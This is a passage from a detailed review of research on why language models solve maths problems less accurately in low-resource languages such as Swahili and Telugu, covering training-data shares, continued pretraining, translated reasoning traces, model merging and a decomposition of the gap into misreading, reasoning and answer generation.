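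Similarity to English does not always improve accuracy. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) found that it had little effect, or even a negative one, on reading comprehension. Models scored higher in Spanish and Italian than in English, although English has far more text. In Hämmerl and colleagues' maths test, the gap was as small for Greek as for Polish, even though Greek uses a different alphabet and has a lower Joshi class.

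The effect of tokenization is hard to separate from that of the amount of training data because developers build tokenizers from a sample of text. Words in a language with little text in that sample tend to be split into more pieces. *The Token Tax* (2025) found that accuracy on knowledge questions fell as the number of tokens per word rose in all 50 combinations of model and subject, though many of the trends were not statistically significant. According to the paper, this probably reflects both the splitting itself and the amount of training data.

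One way to separate these overlapping factors is to include them all in a single statistical model. *DEPART* (2026) does this for 62 languages on reasoning tasks, with separate terms for script, language family, distance from English and tokens per word. It also includes how similar each model's internal representations of the language and English are, which was the most consistent predictor. But more training text could make those representations more similar, so adjusting for similarity could remove part of the effect of training text. Experiments that change the training data therefore give stronger evidence than correlations.

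### When the training data is secret

Most developers don't publish the figures needed for a direct test. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 a score of zero for disclosing its mix of languages, because Meta described how it identified languages but not how much of each it used. Takase and Honda's estimate that Llama 3.1's training data was 92.3% English is at least consistent with Meta's figure of 8% multilingual text.

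Many researchers therefore use a language's share of the web instead. Training data resembles the web to some extent, as *MEXA* (2024) points out, but developers filter and rebalance the text they collect. Russian made up 9.8% of documents in Takase and Honda's sample of Common Crawl, but its published share of Llama 2's training text was 0.13%. Using the web share would overestimate Russian's share of that text by a factor of about 75.

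Web shares can also be wrong or misleading. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (Song, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the imbalance between languages by saying that English makes up 86.2% of the web corpus FineWeb. But EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization* takes its English count from FineWeb and its counts for other languages from a separate corpus, FineWeb-2. The 86.2% may be English's share of the two combined, which may differ from its share of any developer's training data.

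Song and colleagues' own results show how little a language's share of the web can explain. On MGSM, Google's Gemma 2 9B solved 76.4% of the problems in Korean and 75.6% in Swahili, while Qwen 2.5 7B solved 79.6% in Korean but only 15.2% in Swahili. Swahili's share of the web is the same for both models, so it can't account for the 60-point gap between their Swahili scores.

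## What happens when the training data is changed

PaLM's accuracy rose with a language's share of its training text, but the languages with the most text also tended to be closer to English. Researchers can separate the two effects by training one copy of a model on extra Swahili text, leaving another copy unchanged, and testing both on the same Swahili questions. The language and script are the same for both copies, so any difference in scores too large to be chance must come from the extra training.

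It can be hard to tell which part of the training mattered. Training on Swahili maths problems gives a model practice in both maths and Swahili, and also teaches it the answer format used in the test. The model may lose some of what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The most informative experiments therefore compare several kinds of extra training text.

### A trillion tokens of English and Chinese maths

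Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5-7B on 18 trillion tokens in 29 languages. It then made Qwen2.5-Math-7B by continuing the pretraining with over a trillion tokens of maths text in English and Chinese. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) used the two models to test how the extra maths training affected performance in other languages.

They fine-tuned both models on the same 20,000 English reasoning traces, then tested them on MATH-500, which Gemini 2.0 Flash had translated into nine languages. Each model tackled the problems once with its reasoning in English and once with its reasoning in the language of the question. The table shows the percentage solved:

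| Language of the question | General model, English reasoning | Maths model, English reasoning | General model, same-language reasoning | Maths model, same-language reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 89.6 | 91.4 | 76.2 | 39.8 |
| French | 89.6 | 90.6 | 67.2 | 21.2 |
| Japanese | 87.0 | 89.2 | 33.4 | 21.6 |
| Afrikaans | 88.6 | 89.6 | 45.0 | 5.6 |
| Thai | 87.0 | 88.6 | 28.6 | 11.6 |
| Latvian | 82.2 | 81.8 | 19.4 | 6.4 |
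| Marathi | 74.8 | 76.0 | 11.2 | 3.2 |
| Telugu | 74.2 | 80.8 | 9.4 | 3.6 |
| Swahili | 50.4 | 45.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The maths model did slightly better in seven of the nine languages when it reasoned in English. When it reasoned in the question's language, it did 46.0 points worse in French, 39.4 worse in Afrikaans and 36.4 worse in Chinese. The pattern was the same on 60 harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, where the average rose from 23.7% to 29.3% with English reasoning and fell from 6.0% to 1.7% with reasoning in the question's language.

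Part of the fall may come from a strict scoring rule, which counted a response as correct only if at least 90% of its text was in the required language. The maths model often wrote a few sentences of French before switching to English. On the AIME problems, only 34.0% of its French responses met the 90% threshold, compared with 44.7% of the general model's.

Language switching can't explain the whole decline. The published rates imply that when AIME responses stayed in French, the general model got about 35% right and the maths model about 9%. Thai gives clearer evidence, because both models kept to Thai in over 90% of their AIME responses, yet the Thai score on MATH-500 still fell by 17 points.

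These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the exposure hypothesis. The maths model started from the general one, so its training data included just as much French and more Chinese, including more Chinese maths. Yet its reasoning got worse in both languages. The order and mix of the training text must therefore matter as well as the total amount. A long final stage of training without French could have weakened the model's ability to write extended French, but this doesn't explain why its reasoning got worse in Chinese, which also surprised Barua and colleagues.

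### More text in African languages

In *Lugha-Llama*, Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B on 10 billion tokens from WURA, a corpus of 16 African languages plus English, French, Arabic and Portuguese. In two other versions, they replaced 40% of this text with English web pages, using general educational pages in one and pages about maths in the other.

On AfriMGSM, the original Llama averaged 4.5% across 16 African languages. The version trained only on WURA averaged 5.1%, which is one or two more correct answers per language. The version with English maths pages did slightly better, at 5.9%, although it was trained on less African-language text. The model did learn from the WURA text, since its score on AfriQA, a test of factual questions in African languages, rose from 20.1% to 34.2%. But the maths test may have been too hard to show much improvement.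 Llama solved only 16.0% of the problems in English, so it had little mathematical skill to transfer.

The content of the text also matters. In a smaller experiment, Buzaaba and colleagues had GPT-4o translate English educational pages into Swahili. They then trained Llama on a billion tokens of different mixtures and tested it on multiple-choice knowledge questions in Swahili. It scored 41.0% after training on ordinary Swahili text alone, 42.6% when 40% of the mixture was English educational pages, and 46.0% when that 40% was the Swahili translations. The test wasn't about maths, but the results suggest that some of the harm from scarce data comes from a lack of informative text.

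Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AfriqueLLM*, ran a larger experiment with two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. Their main corpus had about 23 billion tokens, mostly in 20 African languages. To this they added about a billion tokens each of Python code and English maths pages, and in some versions one or both of two kinds of translated text. One consisted of 456 million tokens of matching sentences in different languages. The other was 324 million tokens that GPT-4.1 had translated into 17 languages, including maths questions with reasoning and solutions. The table compares an automatic score for translation quality with the percentage of AfriMGSM problems solved:

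| Further pretraining | 4B, translation | 4B, maths | 12B, translation | 12B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 9.3 | 52.5 | 24.1 |
| Main corpus only | 62.7 | 10.7 | 65.8 | 23.8 |
| With code and maths | 62.3 | 14.7 | – | – |
| With code, maths and matching sentences | 63.2 | 14.3 | 65.9 | 27.8 |
| With code, maths and GPT-4.1 translations | 63.2 | 14.8 | 66.2 | 30.9 |
| With all of these | 63.3 | 13.4 | 65.8 | 29.6 |

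The main corpus greatly improved both models' translation but did little for their maths. Yu and colleagues attribute the 12B model's 0.3-point fall in maths to forgetting, but the fall amounts to less than one problem per language. The 4B model's score rose by 4 points when Yu and colleagues added code and maths, though these made up less than a tenth of the training text.

Maths text in African languages may have helped the larger 12B model further. It solved 30.9% of the problems when trained with the GPT-4.1 translations, compared with 27.8% when trained on matching sentences instead. The 4B model gained almost nothing from the same translations. There is no 12B version with only code and maths added, so it is unclear how much of the 12B model's improvement came from translated maths.

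Google's own fine-tuned version of the 12B model scored 36.5% without this extra pretraining. A lack of training in answering questions therefore probably caused much of the pretrained model's difficulty.

### Translated problems and worked solutions

Fine-tuning gives a model that practice with far less data. Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages*, fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 30,000 primary-school problems with solutions, spread equally over nine languages: Afrikaans, Arabic, Hausa, Igbo, Nigerian Pidgin, Somali, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. In one dataset GPT-4o had translated English problems from a collection called OpenMathInstruct, and in another it had written new problems directly in each language. The table gives AfriMGSM accuracy in English and the average for Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu:

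| Starting model | Fine-tuning data | Five African languages | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | None | 14.6% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Problems written by GPT-4o | 31.8% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Translated OpenMathInstruct | 46.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | Translated OpenMathInstruct | 44.6% | 68.4% |
| Lugha-Llama | Translated OpenMathInstruct | 36.0% | 56.0% |

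Scores in the African languages more than tripled after training on the translated problems. The English score also nearly doubled, although none of the data was in English. The accuracy gap between English and the African languages widened from 24.2 to 27.2 points, while the ratio of African-language to English accuracy rose from 0.38 to 0.63.

Some of the improvement in English probably has little to do with learning maths. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs* (Bandarkar and Peng, 2025) reports that the same Llama model scored 79.6% on the English problems without fine-tuning, in a different set-up with two solved examples. The starting score of 38.8% therefore understates what the model could do, and the fine-tuning may partly have taught it to respond in a way that suited the test.

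The last two rows of the table avoid this problem because both models were fine-tuned on the same data. Lugha-Llama had already been trained on billions of tokens of African text, yet it ended up 8.6 points behind ordinary Llama in the African languages and 12.4 points behind in English. The extra pretraining seems to have weakened its maths in every language, and its better command of Yoruba or Hausa did not make up for the loss.

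The content of the fine-tuning data mattered more than its language. When Ogundepo and colleagues used 30,000 translated problems from another collection, BigMath, Llama's Swahili score fell from 42.0% to 13.6%. The score probably fell because BigMath supplies final answers without worked solutions, so the model learned to skip the steps.

Training on maths problems in one language also improved results in others. Models trained on only one language's share of the OpenMathInstruct data averaged 29.8% across the five languages, compared with 46.8% for the model trained on all of it. In Yoruba, the scores were 27.6% and 46.4%. Both models were trained on the same amount of Yoruba, so the additional 18.8 points came from problems in other languages.

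But this kind of transfer mostly didn't extend to languages outside the training set. The model trained on the translated problems solved 28.0% of problems in Xhosa, which is closely related to Zulu. In nine other African languages it averaged about 6%, hardly better than Llama Instruct's 5% before training, and in Twi it solved 4.0%. The extra maths practice helped little in these languages because the model couldn't read the questions.

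### Translated reasoning traces

Harder problems need much longer reasoning, and Barua and colleagues also tested whether models could learn to reason at length in each language. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash translate 1,000 English reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 had generated. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B-Base, the pretrained version of a newer Alibaba model, for each of the nine languages.

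When reasoning in the language of the question, these models solved an average of 78.3% of the MATH-500 problems, while a copy trained on the same 1,000 traces in English solved only 33.4%. Language switching again accounts for part of the difference, because the English-trained copy broke the language rule more often. But it solved only 21.0% of the Telugu problems on MATH-500, even though it kept to Telugu in 90.3% of its AIME responses.

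Training on much more English data made up for the lack of translations in French but not in Telugu. The model solved 89.2% of the MATH-500 problems in French when trained on 20,000 English traces, compared with 87.0% when trained on 1,000 French traces. On the AIME problems in Telugu, it solved 3.3% when trained on the 20,000 English traces and 15.3% when trained on 1,000 Telugu traces.

A thousand traces are far too few to teach a model Telugu, so they probably helped Qwen3 use the Telugu it had already learned in pretraining, which covered 119 languages. The same experiment with Olmo 3 7B, which was trained mainly on English, supports this. Translated traces raised its average on MATH-500 from 35.0% to 51.5%, a much smaller gain than Qwen3's, and its Telugu score on the AIME problems rose only from zero to 1.3%.

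### Adding a second language

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the responses that earn rewards more likely. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 English competition problems. They rewarded correct answers, the right format and the right language. They then repeated the training with the same problems in one to seven more languages, and tested each model on MATH-500 in 11 languages, asking it to reason in the language of the question.

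Training on English alone gave an average accuracy of 54.24%. Adding Russian versions of the problems raised this to 57.87%, a gain of 3.6 points. In the low-resource languages the average rose from 29.53% to 36.27%, even though the added language was Russian. Further languages helped less. For models trained on two or more languages, Yang and colleagues fitted this curve, where $X$ is the number of training languages:

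$$\text{accuracy} = 56.98 \, X^{0.02}$$

According to the curve, doubling the number of languages multiplies accuracy by $2^{0.02}$, or about 1.014. Going from two languages to eight therefore raises accuracy from 57.8% to 59.4%, so the six extra languages together add less than half as much as the first one did.

Yang and colleagues fitted a similar curve, $2.00\,X^{0.29}$, to an index of transfer. The index divides the relative gain in a language the model did not train on by the average relative gain in the training languages. It can be misleading when the starting score in the untrained language is low. If a model trained on English improved from 80% to 84% in English and from 10% to 15% in Swahili, the relative gains would be 5% and 50%, and the index would be 10, although the model would still fail most Swahili problems. They treat both curves as descriptions of their own results, not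 as general laws.

Adding Russian also doubled the number of training examples. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 English problems instead, it averaged 55.82%, so more English alone would have provided 1.6 points of the 3.6-point gain. Mixing languages helped less with 3,000 examples, where English, Russian and French together gave 58.38%, compared with 57.13% for English alone.

Most of the remaining benefit of training on Russian problems seems to be that the model stays accurate when it reasons in the question's language instead of English. Yang and colleagues also tested the models without telling them which language to use. The English-trained model then responded in the wrong language about three-quarters of the time, but it scored 57.82%, almost as high as the 58.43% of the model that had also trained on Russian.

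Adding Bengali, German or Chinese as the second language helped about as much as adding Russian. Translations of the same problems worked better than different problems in each language, even though different problems gave the model more varied practice. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern of one large gain followed by smaller ones.

Yang and colleagues' results also support the Qwen2.5 comparison. The team gave the pretrained general model and the maths model the same English-only reinforcement learning, then averaged each model's scores over 11 languages and four tests, three of maths and one of science. The general model's average rose from 12.00% to 22.45%, while the maths model's rose from 12.25% to only 19.37%. The maths model also responded in the wrong language three times as often as the general model.

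### Rewarding reasoning in the right language

*M2A*, a method from *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025), tries to teach a model better reasoning without pushing it into English. It combines fine-tuning on 1,000 English traces with reinforcement learning on questions that Google Translate has put into other languages. The model earns rewards for writing in the question's language and for reasoning that stays close in meaning to the English trace. The paper compares M2A with ordinary fine-tuning, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the ten non-English languages of MGSM:

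| Further training | Correct answer | Response in the question's language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7% | 99.0% | 58.1% |
| Fine-tuning on English traces | 66.7% | 31.0% | 21.9% |
| Fine-tuning on translated traces | 45.2% | 99.7% | 45.0% |
| M2A | 59.0% | 97.8% | 58.1% |

Fine-tuning on English traces raised accuracy even on Swahili problems, from 14.0% to 18.6%, but the model no longer responded in Swahili at all. Translated traces doubled the share of responses that were both correct and in the right language, from 21.9% with English traces to 45.0%, which agrees with Barua and colleagues. This was still below the original model's 58.1%.

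M2A avoided the damage and raised the English score from 81.2% to 87.3%, but it did not improve the average for the other languages. Accuracy rose in Russian and in French (from 62.4% to 75.7% in French), but fell from 29.6% to 14.9% in Telugu and from 14.0% to 3.7% in Swahili.

*Learn Globally, Speak Locally* also reports versions of M2A that used translations into only one language, either Japanese or Swahili. These did nearly as well as the version with ten, and the paper concludes that training with a single language, even a low-resource one, can produce strong reasoning in many. The maths results support this only weakly, because the ten-language version was no better on average than the untrained model. The evidence is stronger for factual questions about five countries, where using Thai as the only translation language raised the share of correct answers across five languages from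 26.2% to 32.2%, about the same as with all the languages.

### Merging a maths model with a language model

If knowing Swahili and knowing maths are separate skills, a model might be able to learn them separately. Bandarkar and Peng tested this by fine-tuning one copy of a model on about 80,000 English maths examples and another copy on about 80,000 general, non-maths instructions in Bengali, Swahili or Telugu.

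A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and earlier research had linked the first and last layers to handling different languages and the middle ones to maths. Bandarkar and Peng therefore built a merged model from the outer layers of the language copy and the middle layers of the maths copy. They did this with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, from Alibaba, Cohere, Meta and the developers of Falcon. The table gives their average scores on MGSM:

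| Training | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 23.5% | 7.9% | 78.4% |
| English maths only | 26.1% | 25.2% | 7.4% | 81.3% |
| Target language only | 28.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 79.9% |
| Both datasets mixed | 27.9% | 25.1% | 8.2% | 80.4% |
| Merged | 28.7% | 26.7% | 9.2% | 80.9% |

Merging raised scores by 3.1 points in Bengali, 3.2 in Swahili and 1.3 in Telugu, and did better in all three languages than training one model on a mixture of the data. The advantage over the mixture was small, though Bandarkar and Peng found it statistically significant. They reported the best of three ways of dividing the layers, which may slightly overstate the result. The gap between English and Swahili scores hardly changed, falling from 54.9 to 54.2 points.

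A separate check supports the idea that the skills are partly separable. When English maths training changed only the middle layers, the average English score rose from 78.4% to 79.8%, close to the 80.1% from training the whole model. Training only the outer layers did not improve the score. This shows only that the maths copy's most useful changes were in the middle layers. Those layers may still contain some Swahili, and solving Swahili problems may still depend on some overlap between the two skills.

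The gains were small partly because 80,000 instructions can't make up for missing pretraining. Yoon and colleagues got a far larger gain in Telugu by connecting a maths model to mT5, which had already learned the language.

### Which text helps with which skill

How well a model understands a question seems to depend mainly on its general pretraining in the question's language. Qwen2.5-7B solved 50.4% of the Swahili problems in Barua and colleagues' test, and Qwen3-8B solved 71.4%. Both had been trained on the same 20,000 English traces and reasoned in English. Qwen3's pretraining covered 119 languages, compared with 29 for Qwen2.5, but it also used twice as many tokens, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of the two Qwen2.5 models.

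The maths in the training data can be largely in another language. Training on English maths pages improved Gemma's maths in African languages, and training on problems in other languages improved Llama's in Yoruba. The training data still has to include some maths, which is why African-language text alone helped so little.

To reason at length in a language, a model seems to need training on long reasoning in that language, or at least in one other than English, and making the model larger is not enough. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on the same 800,000 traces, and Barua and colleagues tested those from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. When the models reasoned in English, the larger ones scored nearly as well on problems in most of the other languages as on problems in English. When they had to reason in Marathi, Telugu or Swahili, models of every size solved almost none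 of the AIME problems.

The length of the reasoning also matters. On multiple-choice questions that needed much shorter reasoning, the 32B model did better in Chinese and French when it reasoned in those languages rather than English. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the errors that a 70B model made on the AIME problems. Failures to produce a usable answer, such as endless repetition, made up 0.7% of errors when the model reasoned in English and 11.3% when it reasoned in the question's language. The share of misread problems stayed about the same.

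A developer who only needs correct answers to Swahili questions could therefore train a model on general Swahili text and English maths. Explanations that a Swahili-speaking pupil can follow would probably also require training on worked solutions in Swahili. It is unknown whether this would be enough for Twi, because none of these experiments included Twi in the extra training.

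## Misreading the question

A Korean maths problem says that a candle melts by 2 centimetres every hour and asks how much shorter it will be after burning from 1 p.m. to 5 p.m. The answer is 8 centimetres. Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, restated the problem in English as one about a matchstick that shrinks by 2 centimetres every minute. It converted the four hours into 240 minutes, multiplied correctly and got 480 centimetres. It then wrote in its trace that it might have misunderstood the question.

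Kang and colleagues, who report this example, divide the process into understanding, reasoning and response. Given a Swahili problem, a model restates it in English, sometimes after writing that it needs to translate, then reasons in English and responds in Swahili. A language-identification program confirmed that the reasoning traces of five models were mostly in English. The responses were usually in the language of the question, though less often for harder problems.

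The candle and kitten errors both arose in the first stage, but a few examples can't show how much of the gap comes from misreading. To measure that, Kang and colleagues repaired one stage at a time and recorded how much accuracy rose.

### Dividing the gap between the stages

To repair the first stage, they wrote the opening of the reasoning trace themselves. They presented the English version of the problem as the model's understanding of the question, followed by a statement that it would now solve the problem on that basis. They left the Swahili question in the prompt. To repair the last stage, they took the answer from the English trace instead of the Swahili response, in case the model had reached the right number but failed to report it.

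They tested each repair separately and then both together. On the 125 problems at PolyMath's low level, Qwen3-4B had these Swahili scores, averaged over three runs:

| Condition | Symbol | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | $S_0$ | 29.3% |
| English question inserted | $S_U$ | 88.0% |
| Answer taken from the trace | $S_T$ | 31.7% |
| Both | $S_{UT}$ | 90.1% |
| Best language (English), no repair | $S_{max}$ | 96.5% |

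The value of one repair can depend on whether the other is already in place. Kang and colleagues therefore use a Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint gain. It works out what each repair adds when it comes first and when it comes second, and takes the average:

$$\phi_U = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(S_U - S_0) + (S_{UT} - S_T)\right]$$

$$\phi_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(S_T - S_0) + (S_{UT} - S_U)\right]$$

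Here $\phi_U$ is the part of the gap due to understanding and $\phi_T$ the part due to generating the response. A negative result counts as zero. Whatever remains of the gap goes to reasoning:

$$\phi_R = (S_{max} - S_0) - \phi_U - \phi_T$$

For Qwen3-4B in Swahili, the gap is 96.5 − 29.3 = 67.2 points, and the three parts are:

$$\phi_U = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(88.0 - 29.3) + (90.1 - 31.7)\right] = 58.55$$

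$$\phi_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(31.7 - 29.3) + (90.1 - 88.0)\right] = 2.25$$

$$\phi_R = 67.2 - 58.55 - 2.25 = 6.4$$

Understanding therefore accounts for about 58.6 of the 67.2 points, or 87%. The order of the repairs hardly matters here. It matters more for Qwen3-1.7B, where taking the answer from the trace adds only 1.1 points on its own but 11.8 points once the model has the English question. When a model misreads the question, its trace rarely contains a correct answer to recover. With the English question, Qwen3-1.7B often reached the right number in English but failed to give it in its response.

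The same calculation for the other models, using Kang and colleagues' scores, shows how the gap changes with size:

| Model | Swahili, no repair | Swahili, English question inserted | Gap in points | Understanding | Generation | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.2% | 67.7% | 82.9 | 79% | 8% | 13% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.3% | 88.0% | 67.2 | 87% | 3% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3% | 93.3% | 35.0 | 91% | 2% | 6% |
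| Qwen3-14B | 73.3% | 92.0% | 21.9 | 87% | 0% | 13% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7% | 88.8% | 17.3 | 55% | 5% | 40% |

Accuracy on the Swahili questions rises by 66 points from the smallest Qwen model to the largest, but by only 24 points when the models also have the English version. Most of the larger models' gain in Swahili therefore comes from reading the questions better.

Failures to understand the question also account for most of the gap on harder problems. For Qwen3-4B in Swahili, they account for 77% of it at PolyMath's medium level and 86% at the high level. Changing the wording of the inserted opening barely changed the overall result, and two models from other developers showed a similar pattern. Simply repeating the question doesn't explain the gains either. When Kang and colleagues inserted the English version of questions already in English, Qwen3-4B's score fell slightly, from 96.5%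 to 95.2%.

### Translating only the misread questions

In practice, a user with a maths problem in Swahili has no English original to insert, so Kang and colleagues tried machine translation with GPT-4.1. Their method, Selective Translation, uses a detector to avoid translating questions the model already interprets correctly.

The detector is a small neural network that reads Qwen3-4B's internal state at the end of its reasoning trace. They trained it on MGSM problems outside the test set, counting a problem as misread if the model solved it only with the English question inserted. When the detector flags a problem, GPT-4.1 translates it and the model starts again with the translation at the top of its trace. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy with each approach:

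| Language | No translation | Selective Translation | Questions translated | GPT-4.1 translates all | Original English inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.5% | 96.3% | 1.6% | 96.0% | 95.2% |
| German | 88.0% | 88.3% | 3.7% | 88.3% | 89.6% |
| Bengali | 83.2% | 86.7% | 26.1% | 90.4% | 94.4% |
| Telugu | 69.9% | 77.1% | 37.9% | 80.5% | 87.7% |
| Swahili | 29.3% | 81.3% | 86.4% | 85.3% | 88.0% |
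| Average of ten languages | 81.1% | 88.0% | 19.3% | 89.4% | 91.9% |

Selective Translation gets most of the benefit of full translation while translating about a fifth of the questions on average, but that average includes many languages the model reads well. In Swahili, the detector sent 86.4% of the questions for translation, so a service used mainly by Swahili speakers would save little.

The detector works better than asking a language model to judge the trace. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on misread and correctly read questions, was 85.5%, compared with 71.7% for GPT-4.1-mini on the same traces. Misreadings can also be detected early, as a detector given only the first 2,048 tokens of each trace still raised the average score to 87.6%. In languages outside its training set, the detector did well in Wolof, a language of Senegal, but poorly in French.

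Translation was less useful for gpt-oss-20b, which reads these languages better. Translating every question with GPT-4.1 left gpt-oss-20b's average almost unchanged, at 87.9% compared with 88.0% without translation. Its Swahili score rose from 78.7% to 86.4%, but its Bengali score fell from 90.1% to 86.9%. Selective Translation averaged slightly higher, at 88.9%. Translation seems to help when the translator reads the language better than the model does, but it can lower scores when the model could already read the question.

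### What the inserted question can and cannot show

The English text that Kang and colleagues inserted is the original from which the Swahili was translated, so it is better than even a good translation. If the Swahili contains a mistranslation, a model that understands it perfectly may still get the problem wrong, and inserting the original could correct the answer. The formula would count this as a failure of understanding, although the error was in the test.

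GPT-4.1 translated the Swahili questions as written, so its translations give a rough check on how much faulty questions contribute to the gap. They raised Qwen3-4B's Swahili score by 56.0 points, compared with 58.7 for the original English, so faulty questions can explain very little of that gap. They could explain more in Telugu, where the original English raised the score by 17.8 points and GPT-4.1's translation by only 10.6. The 7.2-point difference could come from errors in the Telugu questions or from GPT-4.1's mistakes in reading them.

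The part assigned to reasoning is even less certain, because nobody measured it. It is the remainder, so it includes any other cause of the gap. Qwen3-4B reads German well and reasons in English about German questions, yet the formula assigns 6.7 points of its German gap to reasoning, slightly more than in Swahili. For gpt-oss-20b, the remainder is 10.3 points in German and 6.9 in Swahili. If the remainder measured difficulty in reasoning about questions in low-resource languages, it should be larger in Swahili than in German.

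Faulty questions are a more likely cause. PolyMath takes its low-difficulty questions from MGSM, whose German version has several serious mistranslations. The original question stays in the prompt, so even when a model's trace contains the correct English, the German question may contradict it. A good deal of the 40% of gpt-oss-20b's Swahili gap that the formula assigns to reasoning could therefore have nothing to do with reasoning.

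The design also makes it unlikely that reasoning would account for a large share of the gap. A model that has the English question and reasons in English is doing almost the same task as a model given an English problem, although the Swahili in the prompt could still have distracted it. The experiment shows that these models keep most of their maths ability on a Swahili question once they understand it. It does not test whether they could carry out the same steps in Swahili, which is a separate source of failure even when the question is in English.

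Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis applies to models that reason in English and that it needs checking in languages with less data. Swahili and Telugu are the lowest-resource languages in the analysis, and neither is as hard for current models as Twi.

### Giving a maths model a better reader

Yoon and colleagues had already tested the same idea without supplying any English translation. Their method, LangBridge, connected the maths model MetaMath to mT5's multilingual encoder.

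Yoon and colleagues trained the connection between mT5 and MetaMath on 200,000 English examples and left MetaMath's parameters unchanged. If mT5 represents a Telugu sentence in much the same way as its English equivalent, a connection that works for English should also work for Telugu.

It largely did. The table gives average MGSM scores for the 13-billion-parameter MetaMath, alone and with two sizes of encoder. The high-resource group includes English, and the other group is Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai:

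| Model | Seven high-resource languages | Four other languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath alone | 60.3% | 6.0% | 54.3 points |
| With the smaller encoder | 58.0% | 45.2% | 12.8 points |
| With the larger encoder | 58.7% | 50.7% | 8.0 points |

The larger encoder added 5.5 points in the four low-scoring languages and less than one point in the others, as one would expect if reading the question was the main obstacle. MetaMath itself did not change, so the gain must have come from how it received the question.

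Two comparisons help rule out other explanations. BLOOM, a multilingual model that Yoon and colleagues trained on MetaMath's data, averaged only 16.7% across the 11 languages, so the training examples alone were not enough. MathOctopus, another maths model built on Llama 2, was trained on problems translated into ten languages, but not Telugu. Its 13-billion-parameter version solved 46.4% of the problems in Bengali but only 0.4% in Telugu. LangBridge reached 47.2% in Telugu without any Telugu maths training.

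The method lowered accuracy in English from 70.4% to 66.4% with the larger encoder, probably because some information is lost between the two models. MetaMath is an extreme case, since it could read almost nothing in the four languages. The result shows that fixing how a model reads the question can remove most of a very large gap, but recent models have smaller gaps and may have different problems.

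### Whether translation ability predicts maths scores

If misreading causes most of the gap, models should do best at maths in the languages they translate best. Kang and colleagues tested this by having five models translate ordinary sentences into English. The sentences came from FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in about 200 languages. GPT-4.1 graded the translations from 0 to 100. These grades correlated very strongly (0.951) with each model's maths accuracy in a language divided by its accuracy in its best language.

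A few points strongly influence that figure. Only six of the ratios are below 0.75, all from the three smaller Qwen models in Bengali, Telugu or Swahili. Four of the five models also come from the same family. The correlation shows that a model that translates Swahili very badly also does very badly at Swahili maths, but it is weaker evidence about languages that a model reads fairly well. A third factor, such as more training text, could improve both translation and maths.

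Hämmerl and colleagues found a much weaker link between translation quality and maths accuracy in their 18 additional languages, with a correlation of 0.45 for a subset of their models. If the relationship is linear, translation quality accounts for about 20% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 90% of the variation in Kang and colleagues' ratios.

They also tried two changes to the prompt. One told the model to reason in English about the original question. The other replaced the question with a machine translation back into a high-resource language, usually English. The table gives average difficulty-weighted accuracy over the 18 languages for six of the models:

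| Model | Ordinary prompt | Reasoning in English | Translated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 2.6B | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.8 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.2 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 6.4 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.4 |

Translating the question made most models perform worse and helped only a few small ones slightly. Asking models to reason in English had mixed effects, and the benefit barely correlated with translation quality (0.11). Hämmerl and colleagues conclude that success depends more on how well a model follows instructions than on how well it translates.

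The failure of translation in this experiment is weak evidence against misreading. The translator was NLLB, a Meta system for about 200 languages, and the paper's list of resources links to a version with only 600 million parameters. A large model such as DeepSeek V3.2 may well read Polish or Greek better than NLLB does. Kang and colleagues used the far more capable GPT-4.1 and kept the original question in the prompt. Hämmerl and colleagues' models received only the translation, so they could not recover any number, condition or formula that NLLB lost.

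Misreading also explains why instructing a model to reason in English helps only a little. The instruction doesn't help the model understand a question in Chuvash, and a model that misreads the question will reason in English about the wrong problem.

The two correlations differ partly because Kang and colleagues divided each score by the model's best score, which removes most of the differences in mathematical ability between models. Hämmerl and colleagues compared translation quality with unadjusted accuracy, so a model that translates well but is poor at competition problems would weaken their correlation even if it never misread a question.

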